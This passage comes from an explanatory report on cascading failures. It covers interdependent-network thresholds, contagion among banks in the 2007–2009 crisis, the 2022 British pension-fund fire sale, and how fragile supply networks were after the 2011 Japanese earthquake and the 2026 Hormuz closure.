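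1. A shock removes a random share of A's nodes, along with their partners in B. A fraction p of the nodes survives.
2. Some of the survivors in A have lost their connection to the largest cluster, so they fail.
3. Their partners in B fail too. This breaks links in B and cuts other B nodes off from B's largest cluster, so these also fail.
4. The partners of those nodes fail in A, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until no more nodes fail.

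If a shock removes 40% of the nodes from networks with an average of four links per node, 53% of all nodes still work after the second round of failures and 43% after the third, by the researchers' equations. The next rounds leave 39%, 36% and 34%. The losses keep shrinking, and by the time 30% of the nodes are left, a round removes only about 1.4% of the original total. The losses then grow again, even though the cascade had seemed to be dying out, and the last nodes fail in the fifteenth round. Valdez and colleagues point out that a small effort during the slow stretch could stop the cascade.

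### Where the threshold comes from

A single network is the simpler case. Let P be the fraction of all nodes that end up in the largest cluster. To belong to it, a node must survive the shock, which has probability p, and at least one of its links must lead into the cluster. Because the links are random, the number leading into the cluster follows a Poisson distribution with mean kP, and the chance that there are none is exp(−kP). This gives

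P = p(1 − exp(−kP)).

When P is small, the right-hand side is close to pkP, so a cluster can hold together only if pk is greater than 1. The product pk is the average number of surviving neighbours per node. It plays the same role as the branching ratio in a cascade, but measures how connection spreads instead of how failure spreads. As pk falls towards 1, the cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing.

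With two interdependent networks, a node needs a link into the cluster in A, and its partner needs one in B. The two sets of links are independent of each other, so the probabilities multiply:

P = p(1 − exp(−kP))².

Because of the square, the right-hand side is now close to pk²P² when P is small, and this shrinks much faster than P does. A small joint cluster therefore cannot sustain itself, however gradually the damage reduced it to that size.

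To find the exact threshold, write x for kP and rearrange the equation as pk = x/(1 − exp(−x))². The right-hand side is large when x is very small and also when x is very large. In between it has a minimum, where exp(x) = 1 + 2x. The solution is x = 1.2564, and the minimum value is 2.4554. If pk is below 2.4554, no cluster of any size satisfies the equation and everything fails. Just above it, a fraction 1.2564/k of the nodes is still working. (The preprint's abstract gives the threshold as 2.445, but its derivation gives 2.4554.)

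For an average of four links per node, the two equations give these results:

| Nodes removed by the shock | Nodes still working, single network | Nodes still working, each of two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0 |
| 70% | 9% | 0 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 |

A single network fails when a shock removes 75% of its nodes, but the interdependent pair fails at 38.6%. Just before the pair fails, 31% of its nodes are still working together. After a shock of 20%, the pair is almost as intact as the single network, so a test with moderate damage would reveal little of the difference. Models of production networks have a similarly abrupt threshold.

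These results are exact only for infinitely large networks. In finite networks, a shock of a given size near the threshold will only sometimes destroy the pair, depending on which nodes it hits. The range of shock sizes for which the outcome varies narrows in proportion to one over the square root of the number of nodes. Simulations by Buldyrev and colleagues agreed closely with the theory.

### What makes the collapse gradual

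Few real systems depend on each other so completely. According to La's summary, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin found in 2010 that the collapse changes from abrupt to gradual as the coupling between the networks weakens.

A small change to the equation shows why. Suppose only a fraction q of the nodes in each network have a partner, and the rest can work without one. A node with no partner needs only one link into the cluster, so

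P = p[(1 − q)u + qu²], where u = 1 − exp(−kP).

The term without the square can allow a small cluster to survive. In this version, the collapse is gradual if no more than a third of the nodes have partners and abrupt if more do. When exactly a third have partners and each node has four links, the pair survives until the shock removes 62.5% of its nodes, compared with 38.6% under full dependence. The one-third threshold depends on details such as whether the first shock hits partners together, so it doesn't show how much dependence a real system can tolerate. But the comparison suggests that enabling some nodes to work alone could help a system survive much larger shocks.

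La Rocca, Stanley and Braunstein (2018) acknowledge in *Strategy for stopping failure cascades in interdependent networks* that existing infrastructure is expensive to change in this way. They instead propose reconnecting isolated clusters to the main one while the cascade is still running. They do this only in network B, reasoning that new links are quicker and cheaper to make in a communication network than in a power grid. In one simulation, two sparse networks with about three links per node collapsed when 20% of the nodes failed. When every isolated cluster was successfully reconnected, the networks held out until 80% had failed. The collapse became gradual only when every reconnection succeeded. With a lower success rate, the networks survived more damage than they would have without the strategy, but still collapsed abruptly. The strategy worked best in sparser, more fragile networks.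 It assumes that somebody can add the links before the next round of failures, and there would have been no time to do so in the last 12 seconds of Italy's connection to Europe.

The effect of uneven degrees, where a few hubs have very many links and most nodes have few, is less clear. Hubs help a single network survive random damage because they hold the cluster together and the damage mostly misses them. Buldyrev and colleagues found that uneven degrees make interdependent pairs more vulnerable to random damage. A hub in A fails if its partner in B fails, and that partner may have few links. For the same average degree, a network with more hubs must also have more nodes with few links, and these are easy to cut off.

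La reaches the opposite conclusion with a different model, in which greater variation in degrees makes a widespread cascade less likely. The two results are compatible because the models treat links differently and measure different outcomes. In the first model, links keep nodes working, and the calculation shows whether a large cluster survives the loss of many nodes. In La's model, links can spread failure, and the calculation gives the chance that one or a few random failures set off a large cascade. A node picked at random usually has few links, so its failure usually does not spread. Before applying either result to a real system, an engineer would need to know whether its links mostly keep nodes working or spread failure, and many links do both.

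*Interdependent superconducting networks* (Bonamassa and colleagues, 2023) provides laboratory evidence that mutual dependence can cause an abrupt change. The experiment used two thin layers of disordered superconductor separated by an insulating film. A superconductor carries current without resistance, but a patch that gets too warm loses this property and starts to give off heat. Some of that heat crosses the film and warms the other layer, where more patches stop superconducting and heat the first layer in turn. When the current was strong enough, both layers abruptly switched together to their normal, resistive state.

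The experiment shows that the feedback in the theory can happen in a real material. It is much weaker evidence about infrastructure, because heat inevitably reaches the other layer, whereas a power station may well keep running when its data connection goes down.

### Why dependence can also lower the risk

In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, the link between partners can only do harm. A power station shuts down as soon as its communication node fails, and a working node does nothing for the station except let it keep running. The model therefore cannot show that coupling makes a grid safer, because it leaves out the reason for connecting a grid to a communication network, which is to detect problems and respond to them.

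The rule that only the largest cluster works also describes electricity poorly. On 20 May 1993, cascading line trips separated most of Italy from the European grid. The cut-off area was 4,100 MW short of power, but automatic equipment disconnected pumps and customers, and the frequency settled at about 48.8 Hz. The model would count that area as failed because it was no longer part of the largest cluster. In 2003, Italy was cut off in the same way and its grid failed. UCTE attributes the difference to the instability and voltage collapse that accompanied the 2003 separation. Even then, one small island in the south kept running on a single power station.

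The model also ignores the load that a tripped line shifts onto others, as one did in Switzerland. Zhuang, Arenas and Yağan (2017), in *Cascading failures in interdependent systems under a flow redistribution model*, accept the largest-cluster rule for communication networks but not for networks that carry a flow. In their model, each line has a load and a capacity, and when a line in A fails, a set fraction of its load goes to B while the rest stays in A. Sharing some load made each network more robust than it was alone, and an intermediate fraction was generally best. The final collapse was still abrupt in every case, though smaller drops sometimes came first and could have served as a warning. Their model shares the load equally among all working lines, which real grids don't do.

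*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) finds a similar trade-off. A few connections to a neighbour make a network's largest cascades less frequent, because the neighbour can absorb excess load. Beyond a critical number of connections, the largest cascades become more frequent again, because cascades spread more easily from the neighbour and each new connection adds load. Across the two networks together, this added load makes the largest cascades bigger. Networks with more capacity also cause larger cascades in those with less, which could push owners into an arms race for capacity.

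These load models only partly answer Buldyrev and colleagues, because they describe connections that provide an alternative route, such as a line between two power grids. A power station's need for a control signal provides no such route. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) address the original case directly in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*. They compared simple models of spreading failure with models that calculate how power flows, first for a grid alone and then for a grid coupled to a communication network.

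The comparison showed that the simple models underestimated the danger to the grid alone, which was much more vulnerable when power flows were modeled realistically. They also exaggerated the harm from coupling. In the simple coupled model, no coupling at all was best, but in most of the realistic versions, more coupling made the grid less vulnerable. The exception was an extreme case, assumed throughout by Buldyrev and colleagues, in which losing communications immediately caused a failure in the grid. In that case, more coupling could be harmful.

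Valdez and colleagues concede much of this. They describe their field's models as simplified pictures that show what kinds of behaviour are possible, and they leave predictions about particular systems to engineers. They add that a realistic model has so many parameters that it is hard to see which mechanism produces the result. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it does not justify presenting the Italian blackout as an example of what the models describe.

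Korkali and colleagues' exception also implies that the effect of coupling depends on what each device does in the first minutes after it loses its data connection. A power station that holds its last setting, or a relay that measures frequency locally, can benefit from the communication network without failing along with it. After the blackout, GRTN and ETRANS installed direct phone lines between their control rooms that did not depend on any other telecom carrier.

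## The financial crisis of 2007–2009: how diversified banks failed together

The financial crisis of 2007–2009 began with losses on American home loans and ended with governments rescuing banks in North America and Europe. The first losses were too small to explain the crisis on their own. In early 2007 Americans owed about $1.3 trillion on subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit records. The fall in technology shares between 2000 and 2002 had wiped out about $5 trillion in market value without a banking crisis.

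Banks had bought mortgages almost entirely with borrowed money, much of it due for repayment within days, whereas most people who lost money on technology shares had bought them with their own savings. Many banks held similar mortgages and owed money to one another, and when trouble came they all had to sell at once.

### From mortgage losses to rescues

Banks had bundled thousands of mortgages into securities. They expected a mixture of loans from many states to be safe, because American house prices had rarely fallen everywhere at once. From 2006 prices fell across most of the country, and the mixture gave little protection because so many borrowers defaulted.

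A bank's equity, or capital, is its assets minus its debts, and its leverage is the ratio of its assets to its equity. In their research survey *Contagion in Financial Networks*, Glasserman and Young note that leverage rose before the crisis, some banks had extremely thin capital, and large institutions had come to rely more on short-term funding.

Much of that funding came through repo, in which a lender provides cash, often overnight, and holds securities as a guarantee. If the lender advances 95 against securities worth 100, a bank needs only 5 of its own money to hold them. Lenders can cause a bank run without refusing to lend. If they become nervous and advance only 90, the bank's 5 supports only 50 of securities, and it has to sell half of what it holds.

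In August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could not value their mortgage securities. Lenders became wary of any borrower that might hold similar securities. Bear Stearns, a Wall Street investment bank, lost its short-term funding in March 2008, and JPMorgan bought it with help from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank with more than $600 billion of assets, found no buyer and filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008.

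The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities. The Reserve Primary Fund, which savers used much like a bank account, announced that its shares were worth less than the dollar they had cost. Just over 1% of the fund was in Lehman debt, but investors pulled hundreds of billions of dollars out of it and similar funds, which had been lending to banks and companies. In October the US Congress authorised $700 billion for rescues, and the British government took large stakes in two of the country's biggest banks.

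Queen Elizabeth II asked why nobody had foreseen the crisis. The British Academy's answer, which Helbing quotes, was that people had mostly done their own jobs well. The individual risks had looked small, but "the risk to the system as a whole was vast".

### How diversification makes banks alike

Diversification makes a bank safer by spreading its money over several assets. But if every bank does this, they all end up holding the same assets. Suppose there are two assets whose losses are independent, each equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. A bank fails if it loses more than 0.8 of its money.

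Suppose two assets have independent losses, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a bank fails if it loses more than 0.8. If each bank holds a different asset, each fails 20% of the time, and both fail together 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If each bank instead holds half of both assets, it fails only when the two assets' losses add up to more than 1.6, which happens ½ × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8% of the time. Because the banks now have the same portfolio, they always fail together. Diversification therefore cuts each bank's chance of failure from 20% to 8% but doubles the chance that both fail, from 4% to 8%.

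| What each bank holds | One given bank fails | At least one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One asset, different for each bank | 20% | 36% | 4% |
| Three quarters in its own asset, a quarter in the other's | 10.7% | 16% | 5.3% |
| Half of each asset | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The split in the middle row provides most of the reduction in each bank's risk of failure while adding little risk of joint failure. Moving from there to equal shares makes each bank only slightly safer but raises the chance of a joint failure by half.

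*Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) shows that this trade-off is general, and that full diversification stops being desirable once joint failures bring extra costs. They usually do, because the banks that could otherwise buy a failed bank's loans and take over its customers have failed too.

In the example, holding separate assets is better than holding equal shares only if a joint failure costs more than eight times as much as a single one. If the banks were safer and failed only when they lost more than 0.99, that threshold would rise to 198 times. On these assumptions, a regulator would usually want safe banks to diversify.

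These assumptions are too optimistic, though, because real losses can be far larger than usual. Suppose two assets each independently have a 1% chance of losing all their value and otherwise lose nothing, and a bank fails if it loses a tenth of its money. If two banks each hold a different asset, each bank fails 1% of the time, and both fail together once in 10,000. If both banks split their money equally between the assets, the collapse of either asset ruins both banks, so both fail about 2% of the time. Diversification then makes even each individual bank less safe. *Network versus portfolio structure in financial systems* (2013) describes the same pattern, in which diversification becomes more dangerous, and differences between banks more valuable, as extreme losses become more likely.

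Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist Robert May similarly warned in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011) that when banks each reduce their own risk in the same way, they can make the whole system more likely to collapse. Banks can also become alike by using the same risk models or AI systems.

Some evidence suggests that American banks were more diversified than was good for the system. *Systemic risk in dynamical networks with stochastic failure criterion* (2014) uses the balance sheets of US commercial banks from 1976 to 2008 to measure how evenly they spread their loans over ten sectors. The banks' average score was 0.51, compared with 0.33 for random allocation, and this higher score put them in a riskier range of the study's model. But five of the ten sectors were kinds of property lending, so a bank could score well and still depend heavily on property prices.

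Not all the banks that failed were diversified. Lehman had bet heavily on property, and Northern Rock, a British bank whose depositors queued to withdraw their money in September 2007, did little except mortgage lending. Some institutions came to depend on housing by spreading their money and others by specialising, so both groups were exposed to the same fall in prices.

### Debts between banks

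Banks that hold similar assets can fail from a common cause. Debts between banks can also cause a cascade, because a bank that defaults leaves its creditors with less money to pay their own debts.

To work out who can pay whom, economists use a model that Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe published in 2001. Each bank pays its debts in full if it can. Otherwise, it pays out everything it has, divided among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them:

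payment by bank i = the smaller of (what i owes) and (i's outside assets after the shock + what other banks pay i).

Each payment depends on the others, so the equations must be solved together. One way is to assume at first that everyone pays in full, see which banks fall short, reduce their payments, and repeat until the payments stop changing.

*How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?* (Glasserman and Young, 2013) gives an example of a network with one large bank at the center and four small banks around it. The large bank has outside assets of 150, owes 100 to outside creditors and owes 10 to each small bank, so its equity is 10. Each small bank has equity of 5. A loss of 10 wipes out the large bank's equity, but the bank can still pay all its creditors. After a loss of 80, it has 70 left to cover debts of 140, so every creditor receives half of what it is owed. Each small bank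 then loses 5, which is all of its equity, so the small banks default only if the large bank loses more than 80.

If the central bank loses 100, its outside creditors bear about 64. Its owners lose 10, the owners of the small banks lose 20, and the small banks' outside creditors lose the remaining 6. The cascade reaches every bank, but most of the loss falls on creditors outside the banking system at the first step, because they had provided most of the central bank's funding.

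The result depends on who gets paid first. If the outside creditors had priority over the small banks, a loss of just over 30 would be enough to make all four small banks default.

### Why more links can help and harm

In *Contagion in Financial Networks* (2008), Gai and Kapadia simulated 1,000 banks that lend to one another at random. Each bank has capital worth 4% of its assets and has lent 20% of its assets to other banks in equal amounts. A bank with four borrowers loses 5% of its assets if one defaults and nothing is recovered, so it fails. A bank with eight borrowers loses 2.5% and survives, but a second default would make it fail.

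More links between banks therefore give failure more routes to spread, but they make each loss smaller. A cascade can spread widely only if the branching ratio, here the average number of creditors that one bank's default would ruin, is above 1. The ratio is below 1 when banks have very few links, because each bank has few creditors, and also when they have very many, because few creditors are vulnerable to a single default.

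In the simulations, the failure of one random bank caused a large cascade about 80% of the time when banks had an average of three or four borrowers. When the average was above eight, large cascades occurred in at most five of 1,000 runs, but every bank failed in those runs. Once many banks have failed, even a well-diversified lender has several bad loans at once. Gai and Kapadia call such a system "robust-yet-fragile". In a draft dated March 2008, six months before Lehman failed, they warn that having survived large shocks in the past is a poor guide to the future.

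Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, derive the size of shock at which dense links between banks go from helpful to harmful. In their model, each of n banks has the same amount of spare cash after paying its senior creditors, such as depositors, who are paid before other banks. The threshold is the total spare cash in the system, or n times that amount.

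Suppose ten banks have 2 each to spare, so the threshold is 20. A shock of 15 to one bank leaves it 13 short. If that bank has borrowed equally from the other nine, each of them loses about 1.4 and survives. If the banks form a ring, in which each has borrowed from only one other, the first creditor loses 13, absorbs 2 and passes on 11. The next passes on 9, and six creditors fail before the seventh absorbs the remaining 1. The table assumes that debts between banks are large enough to pass on such losses and that failing banks recover nothing by selling their projects.

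| Pattern of lending among ten banks | Failures after a shock of 15 | Failures after a shock of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 7 | 10 |
| Every bank lends to every other | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, with every bank lending to all others in its group | 5 | 5 |

With separate groups, the senior creditors of the failed bank bear more of the loss, and the other group is unaffected. No pattern is best for both shocks, so a regulator has to decide which kind to prepare for. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 limits how much any single counterparty may owe a financial firm. This encourages firms to spread their lending, which in the model helps against the smaller shock but not the larger one.

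The threshold also falls when several banks take a loss at once. If p banks are hit, the threshold is the total spare cash divided by p. When five of the ten banks are hit, each loss needs to exceed only 4 to bring down a fully connected system. Similar assets therefore make debts between banks more dangerous, because the creditors that should absorb a loss have already used up their spare cash on their own losses.

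### Forced selling

A bank can also harm others to which it owes nothing. A bank with assets of 100 and equity of 4 has leverage of 25. If it loses 1, its assets fall to 99 and its equity to 3, so its leverage rises to 33. To get back to 25, it has to cut its assets to 75 by selling 24 and repaying debt. Its lenders may insist on this even if its managers would prefer to wait.

If one small bank does this, prices hardly move. But if many identical banks do it together, their sales might push prices down by 1%. Each bank then loses another 0.75 on the 75 it still holds and has to sell 18 more. If prices keep falling in proportion to sales, each bank's loss grows from 1 to about 2.5, and it sells about 60 of its original 100. If prices are twice as sensitive to sales, the banks lose almost all of their equity. Economists call this a fire sale. Most of the loss comes from the banks' combined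 selling, even though each bank is acting prudently by reducing its leverage.

Gai and Kapadia added fire sales to their simulation by assuming that prices fall 10% when failed banks sell a tenth of the system's outside assets. By their formula, the price fall alone wipes out the capital of every remaining bank once just under 5% of banks have failed. They found that fire sales made cascades larger and more likely, but the main results changed little because cascades in the basic model were already so wide. They think their model understates the effect because its banks sell only after they fail, while real banks sell earlier to avoid failing.

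### British pension funds in September 2022

In 2022, a fire sale of British government bonds, about the safest asset a British investor can buy, nearly got out of control. Many pension schemes had promised fixed pensions decades ahead. The value of these promises rises when interest rates fall, so the schemes wanted assets that would also rise. They invested in funds that borrowed money to buy extra long-term government bonds, a strategy called liability-driven investment.

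On 23 September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Within days the yield on 30-year government bonds rose by more than a percentage point, and their prices fell sharply. Suppose a fund holds £100 of bonds, £60 of them bought with borrowed money, and prices drop by 20%. Its equity falls from £40 to £20, and its leverage rises from 2.5 to 4. To bring leverage back to 2.5, it has to find new money or sell £30 of its remaining £80 of bonds. Many funds had to sell the same bonds in the same week, which lowered prices again and led to further demands for cash.

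Most of the schemes could still expect to pay their pensions. Higher interest rates had reduced the value of the pensions they owed by more than they had lost on bonds, so many were better off on paper. But they could not get cash to their funds quickly enough, because the funds needed it within hours and trustees sometimes took days to approve a transfer. Bank of England staff later attributed at least half of the fall in bond prices to the forced selling.

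On 28 September the Bank of England offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-term bonds a day. It had bought about £19 billion when it stopped on 14 October. Prices recovered on the day of the announcement, before the Bank had bought much, because the funds no longer had to worry about finding a buyer.

### Which mechanism did most of the damage

Funding runs and fire sales probably did more damage in 2007–2009 than debts between banks. Glasserman and Young compared a banking network with the same banks without their debts to one another, and found that the debts typically added only modest expected losses across a wide range of shocks. They also found that a given group of banks was often more likely to fail from outside losses hitting them all directly than from another bank's default. The exceptions are networks in which a large, highly leveraged bank owes much of its debt to other financial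 institutions.

Gai and Kapadia report that researchers who had earlier simulated real banking systems found limited scope for such cascades in the United States and Britain, and somewhat more in Germany and the Netherlands.

Acemoglu and colleagues object that Glasserman and Young's model has no senior creditors outside the network, which in effect limits the size of a shock and therefore of the cascade. This is a fair criticism. In the example with the central bank, giving outside creditors priority reduced the loss needed for a cascade from 80 to 30. Repo lenders do have priority in practice, because they hold securities as collateral. We cannot settle the matter from the historical record, because governments rescued AIG and several large banks before their creditors had to take the losses.

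The Reserve Primary Fund is a clearer case. Its direct loss from Lehman was about 1% of its assets, and the withdrawals that followed were far larger. Glasserman and Young also cite an estimate by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, of the losses firms took because the parties they dealt with had become less creditworthy. Defaults caused only about a third of these losses. The rest came from falls in market value because default had become more likely.

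So links between banks mattered more because lenders feared unpaid debts than because of the unpaid debts themselves. A lender that does not know who will lose money on Lehman can protect itself by refusing to lend to anyone. That refusal hurts even banks that had no dealings with Lehman, and a model of who owes what to whom will miss this effect.

### What the reforms changed

After the crisis, the international Basel III rules raised the minimum requirement for the strictest kind of capital from 2% to 4.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5%. More capital makes a bank less likely to fail. Unlike many improvements to individual parts, it also weakens the links through which failure spreads, because the bank has to sell less after a loss. With equity of 8 instead of 4, the bank that lost 1 would restore its leverage by selling 11.5 instead of 24.

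A capital requirement does not make banks less alike. Zhou (2010), in *Why the micro-prudential regulation fails?*, finds in a theoretical model that such a requirement makes each bank take less risk but links the banks' risks more closely. Rules can also push banks towards the same assets, since every bank has a reason to hold whatever the rules count as safe. Some borrowing has moved to firms that the banking rules do not cover. Investment funds, insurers, pension funds and other non-banks now hold about half of the world's financial assets. They include the British funds that came under stress in 2022.

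Regulators also moved many derivatives to central clearing houses. A clearing house stands between the two sides of each trade, so each side deals only with the clearing house. If A owes B 10, B owes C 10 and C owes A 10, the clearing house can cancel all three debts. It also requires a deposit, called margin, from every member. AIG had sold protection on mortgage securities without setting aside enough money to cover it, and a clearing house would have required margin from the start.

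However, the financial system now depends heavily on the clearing house itself. It is designed to survive the default of its largest members, but if it failed, nearly every large bank would take a loss on the same day. It also demands more margin when markets become volatile, which is when cash is hardest to find. In March 2020, as the pandemic disrupted markets, clearing houses worldwide increased the initial margin they required by about $300 billion. The increase helped protect the clearing houses, but some members had to sell assets to pay it.

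Central banks can stop a fire sale more directly by lending cash against assets that would sell for too little in a panic. This works well when the borrower is solvent but short of cash, as most of the pension schemes were in 2022. In the middle of a crisis, it is much harder to tell whether a bank is insolvent or only short of cash, and if the central bank guesses wrong, the public bears the loss. Firms that expect a rescue also have less reason to keep cash.

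British regulators told liability-driven funds to hold enough spare assets to withstand a rise in bond yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. In 2025 the Bank of England also opened a facility to lend directly to pension funds and insurers if the government bond market stops working properly again.

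## Supply networks: how production can stop although most suppliers deliver

A factory that has run short of one component needs that particular component, unlike a solvent bank that has run short of cash, which a central bank can rescue because any cash will do. In 1998, two strikes at General Motors parts plants led 100 other parts plants and 26 assembly plants to shut down, and cost the company $2.83 billion in earnings.

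A manufacturer needs all its essential inputs at the same time, so each additional input is another way for production to stop. This makes supply networks more fragile than road networks, where a driver needs only one open route and extra roads provide alternatives. Two engine suppliers can replace each other, as two roads can, but neither can help an aircraft maker that is waiting for a navigation system.

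### A threshold in the reliability of suppliers

Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020) model this difference in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*. Each product needs m different inputs, and each firm has n possible suppliers for each input. The link to any one supplier works with probability x, and might fail because of a late shipment, a misunderstood order or a refused loan. The suppliers need their own inputs, and so on up the chain to firms that use only ordinary goods.

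Let r be the chance that a firm can produce. A supplier delivers if it can produce and the link to it works, which has probability xr. All n suppliers of one input fail with probability (1 − xr)^n, so at least one delivers with probability 1 − (1 − xr)^n. The firm needs this to happen for all m inputs. In a very long chain, a firm and its suppliers are in the same position and have the same r, so

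r = (1 − (1 − xr)^n)^m.

Suppose each product needs two inputs and each input has two suppliers. Writing y for xr turns the equation into 1 = x · y(2 − y)². The largest value of y(2 − y)² is 32/27, at y = 2/3, so the equation has a solution above zero only if x is at least 27/32, or about 0.844. At that point firms can still make 79% of products, but just below it they can make none. The drop is sudden for the same reason as in interdependent networks, where a part also needs several things at once and so the probabilities multiply. If each firm needed only one specialised input, output would fall gradually to zero as x fell to 0.5.

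The formula describes an endless chain. Applying it one tier at a time gives the results for shorter ones:

| Chance that a link works | Products made, three tiers | Products made, ten tiers | Products made, endless chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.90 | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.85 | 91% | 87% | 86% |
| 0.80 | 82% | 42% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 69% | under 1% | 0 |

At 0.80, four out of five links work, and the share of firms that can produce falls by only about five percentage points at each of the first few tiers. The losses then grow, and by the fourteenth tier only 1% of firms can produce. In a real economy with a limited number of tiers, production would fall steeply rather than all at once, but the fall can be steep enough that the difference hardly matters.

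### Why sensible firms can end up near the edge

Firms can make their supply links more reliable by visiting a supplier's factory, querying an odd instruction before it leads to a faulty part, or looking for another supplier. In the model, each firm pays for its own effort and weighs the cost against the profit it would lose if it could not produce. It ignores the benefit to its customers and their customers, so firms spend too little.

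Elliott and colleagues use competition to explain why a network stays at the threshold, since spending too little would not by itself hold it there. When conditions worsen and some firms can no longer produce, the others face fewer competitors and earn more, so they have more reason to protect their supplies. When conditions improve, more firms produce, profits fall and suppliers become more dependable, so firms spend less on each link than they otherwise would. Over a range of costs, the number of working firms therefore changes while x stays almost exactly at the threshold. The value of x rises safely above the threshold only when reliable links are cheap enough relative to profits.

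A planner who chose x for everyone would never stop at the threshold, because a little more reliability there brings a very large gain in output. The proof that firms do stop at the threshold covers products with three or more inputs, and numerical tests suggest that the result also holds for two.

A network in this state can withstand a fire at one factory, but not a slight loss of reliability everywhere, which a credit squeeze or an epidemic might cause. Elliott and colleagues also cite evidence that firms take several quarters to rebuild their supply relationships.

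The economic argument is convincing, but it has not been tested against any particular economy, since the researchers do not measure x anywhere. Their nearest historical example is the former Soviet Union, where supply relationships broke down during the move to a market economy. So much else went wrong at the same time that the example can't properly test the argument.

### How far the 2011 earthquake spread

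The earthquake and tsunami in Japan on 11 March 2011 provide much better data. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output, so economists could look for damage among firms the disaster had not hit directly. In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used a credit agency's records of who bought from whom, covering about half of all Japanese firms. They compared the following year's sales growth at firms close to the disaster in the supply network with growth at firms further away.

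| Relation to a firm in the disaster area | Change in sales growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Customer | −3.8 |
| Customer's customer | −2.8 |
| Supplier | −3.1 |
| Supplier's supplier | −2.1 |

The customers lacked inputs, and the suppliers lost orders. The effects were smaller still at greater distances. Using a model fitted to these data, the economists estimate that the disaster reduced Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. Without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the reduction would have been 0.21 points, so the links more than doubled the damage. The damage also depends on where an earthquake strikes. The same model gives a probability above 10% that a major earthquake in the Tokai region, a hub of Japanese manufacturing, will reduce growth by up to 2.17 points within 30 years.

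This is strong evidence that supply failures spread, but it shows no sign of a sudden collapse in production. The shock weakened with each step along the supply chain, and the economy as a whole lost about half a percentage point of growth. Carvalho and colleagues also found that firms could replace some inputs with others to a limited degree, whereas Elliott and colleagues assume that nothing can replace an essential input. But a factory that closed for a month and then caught up would barely appear in annual sales figures, and inputs are harder to replace in a month than in a year.

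### Firms whose failure would matter most

Every firm in Elliott and colleagues' model is tiny, so no single failure can harm the whole network, but real firms vary more in size. In *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the trade between 91,595 Hungarian firms from value added tax records for 2017. They removed each firm in turn and calculated how much of the network's output would be lost if nobody replaced what the firm sold or bought.

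The answer was less than 1% for 99.8% of firms, but about 23% for 32 firms. These 32 scored about the same because roughly two thirds of them depend on one another so closely that if one fails, the others do too. The rest are small companies that supply this group with something essential, so a firm's size was a poor guide to whether it belonged among the 32.

Industry statistics would not have revealed them either. Among Hungarian makers of electronic components, 56% of pairs of firms had no supplier industry in common, so the effect of losing a firm depends heavily on which firm it is.

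The 23% figure depends on the model's assumptions and is not a forecast. Diem and colleagues decided by industry which inputs a firm cannot do without, treating physical inputs as essential for manufacturers and services as partly dispensable. When they treated every input as essential, 66 firms scored about 42%, and the group of very risky firms disappeared when they treated none as essential. The calculation also leaves out imports and exports, which are large in Hungary, and keeps the network fixed, whereas real customers would start looking for another supplier on the first day.

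In September 2025, a cyberattack halted production at Jaguar Land Rover, a large British carmaker. According to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), British production of motor vehicles and trailers fell by 28.6% that month, which took 0.17 percentage points off GDP. Some of the fall came from restructuring at plants that make commercial vehicles. Over the whole quarter, the ONS found that the industry took 0.06 points off GDP, about what a single bad month would produce.

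An independent cybersecurity body estimated the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion and the number of organisations affected at more than 5,000, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. The disruption to one company's computers did a lot of harm, but it was far from causing a national collapse. A carmaker is near the end of its supply chain, so when it stops production, its suppliers mostly lose orders. The Hungarian calculation suggests that losing a little-known firm further up the chain could do more harm.

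### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, effectively closed to shipping after the US-Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. Naphtha, a liquid refined from crude oil, was among the materials that became scarce. Chemical plants turn it into ethylene, which other plants use to make plastics.

Japan's two sources of naphtha, imports and domestic refining, both depended on the Middle East. Japan imported 60% of its naphtha and refined the rest at home. Nippon.com's *Japan's Naphtha Shock* puts the share of the total supply that came directly from the Middle East at a little over 40%. But Japanese refineries also get more than 90% of their crude oil from the region. Including naphtha made from that crude, Hatanaka (2026), in *Uncertainties for the Japanese Economy Caused by the Naphtha Problem*,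 puts the share at more than 80%. Domestic refineries could therefore serve as a backup for imports only while the Strait of Hormuz was open.

In March, Japanese production of polyethylene fell by 27% and of polypropylene by 15%, according to the government figures in Reuters' *Japan March industrial production falls on chemical output decline* (2026). Ethylene plants ran at less than 70% of capacity for the first time since records began in 1996. Even in March 2009, after the collapse of Lehman Brothers, they had run at 74.1%. Routine maintenance contributed to the fall, as did the strait. Adnkronos' *Japan Ethylene Facility Operation Rate Hits Record Low in March* (2026) reports that four of the country's twelve ethylene plants were closed for regular inspections, while six others had cut production because they were unsure of getting naphtha. An ethylene plant needs to run at about 60–70%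 of capacity to stay stable, so the plants could not cut production much further.

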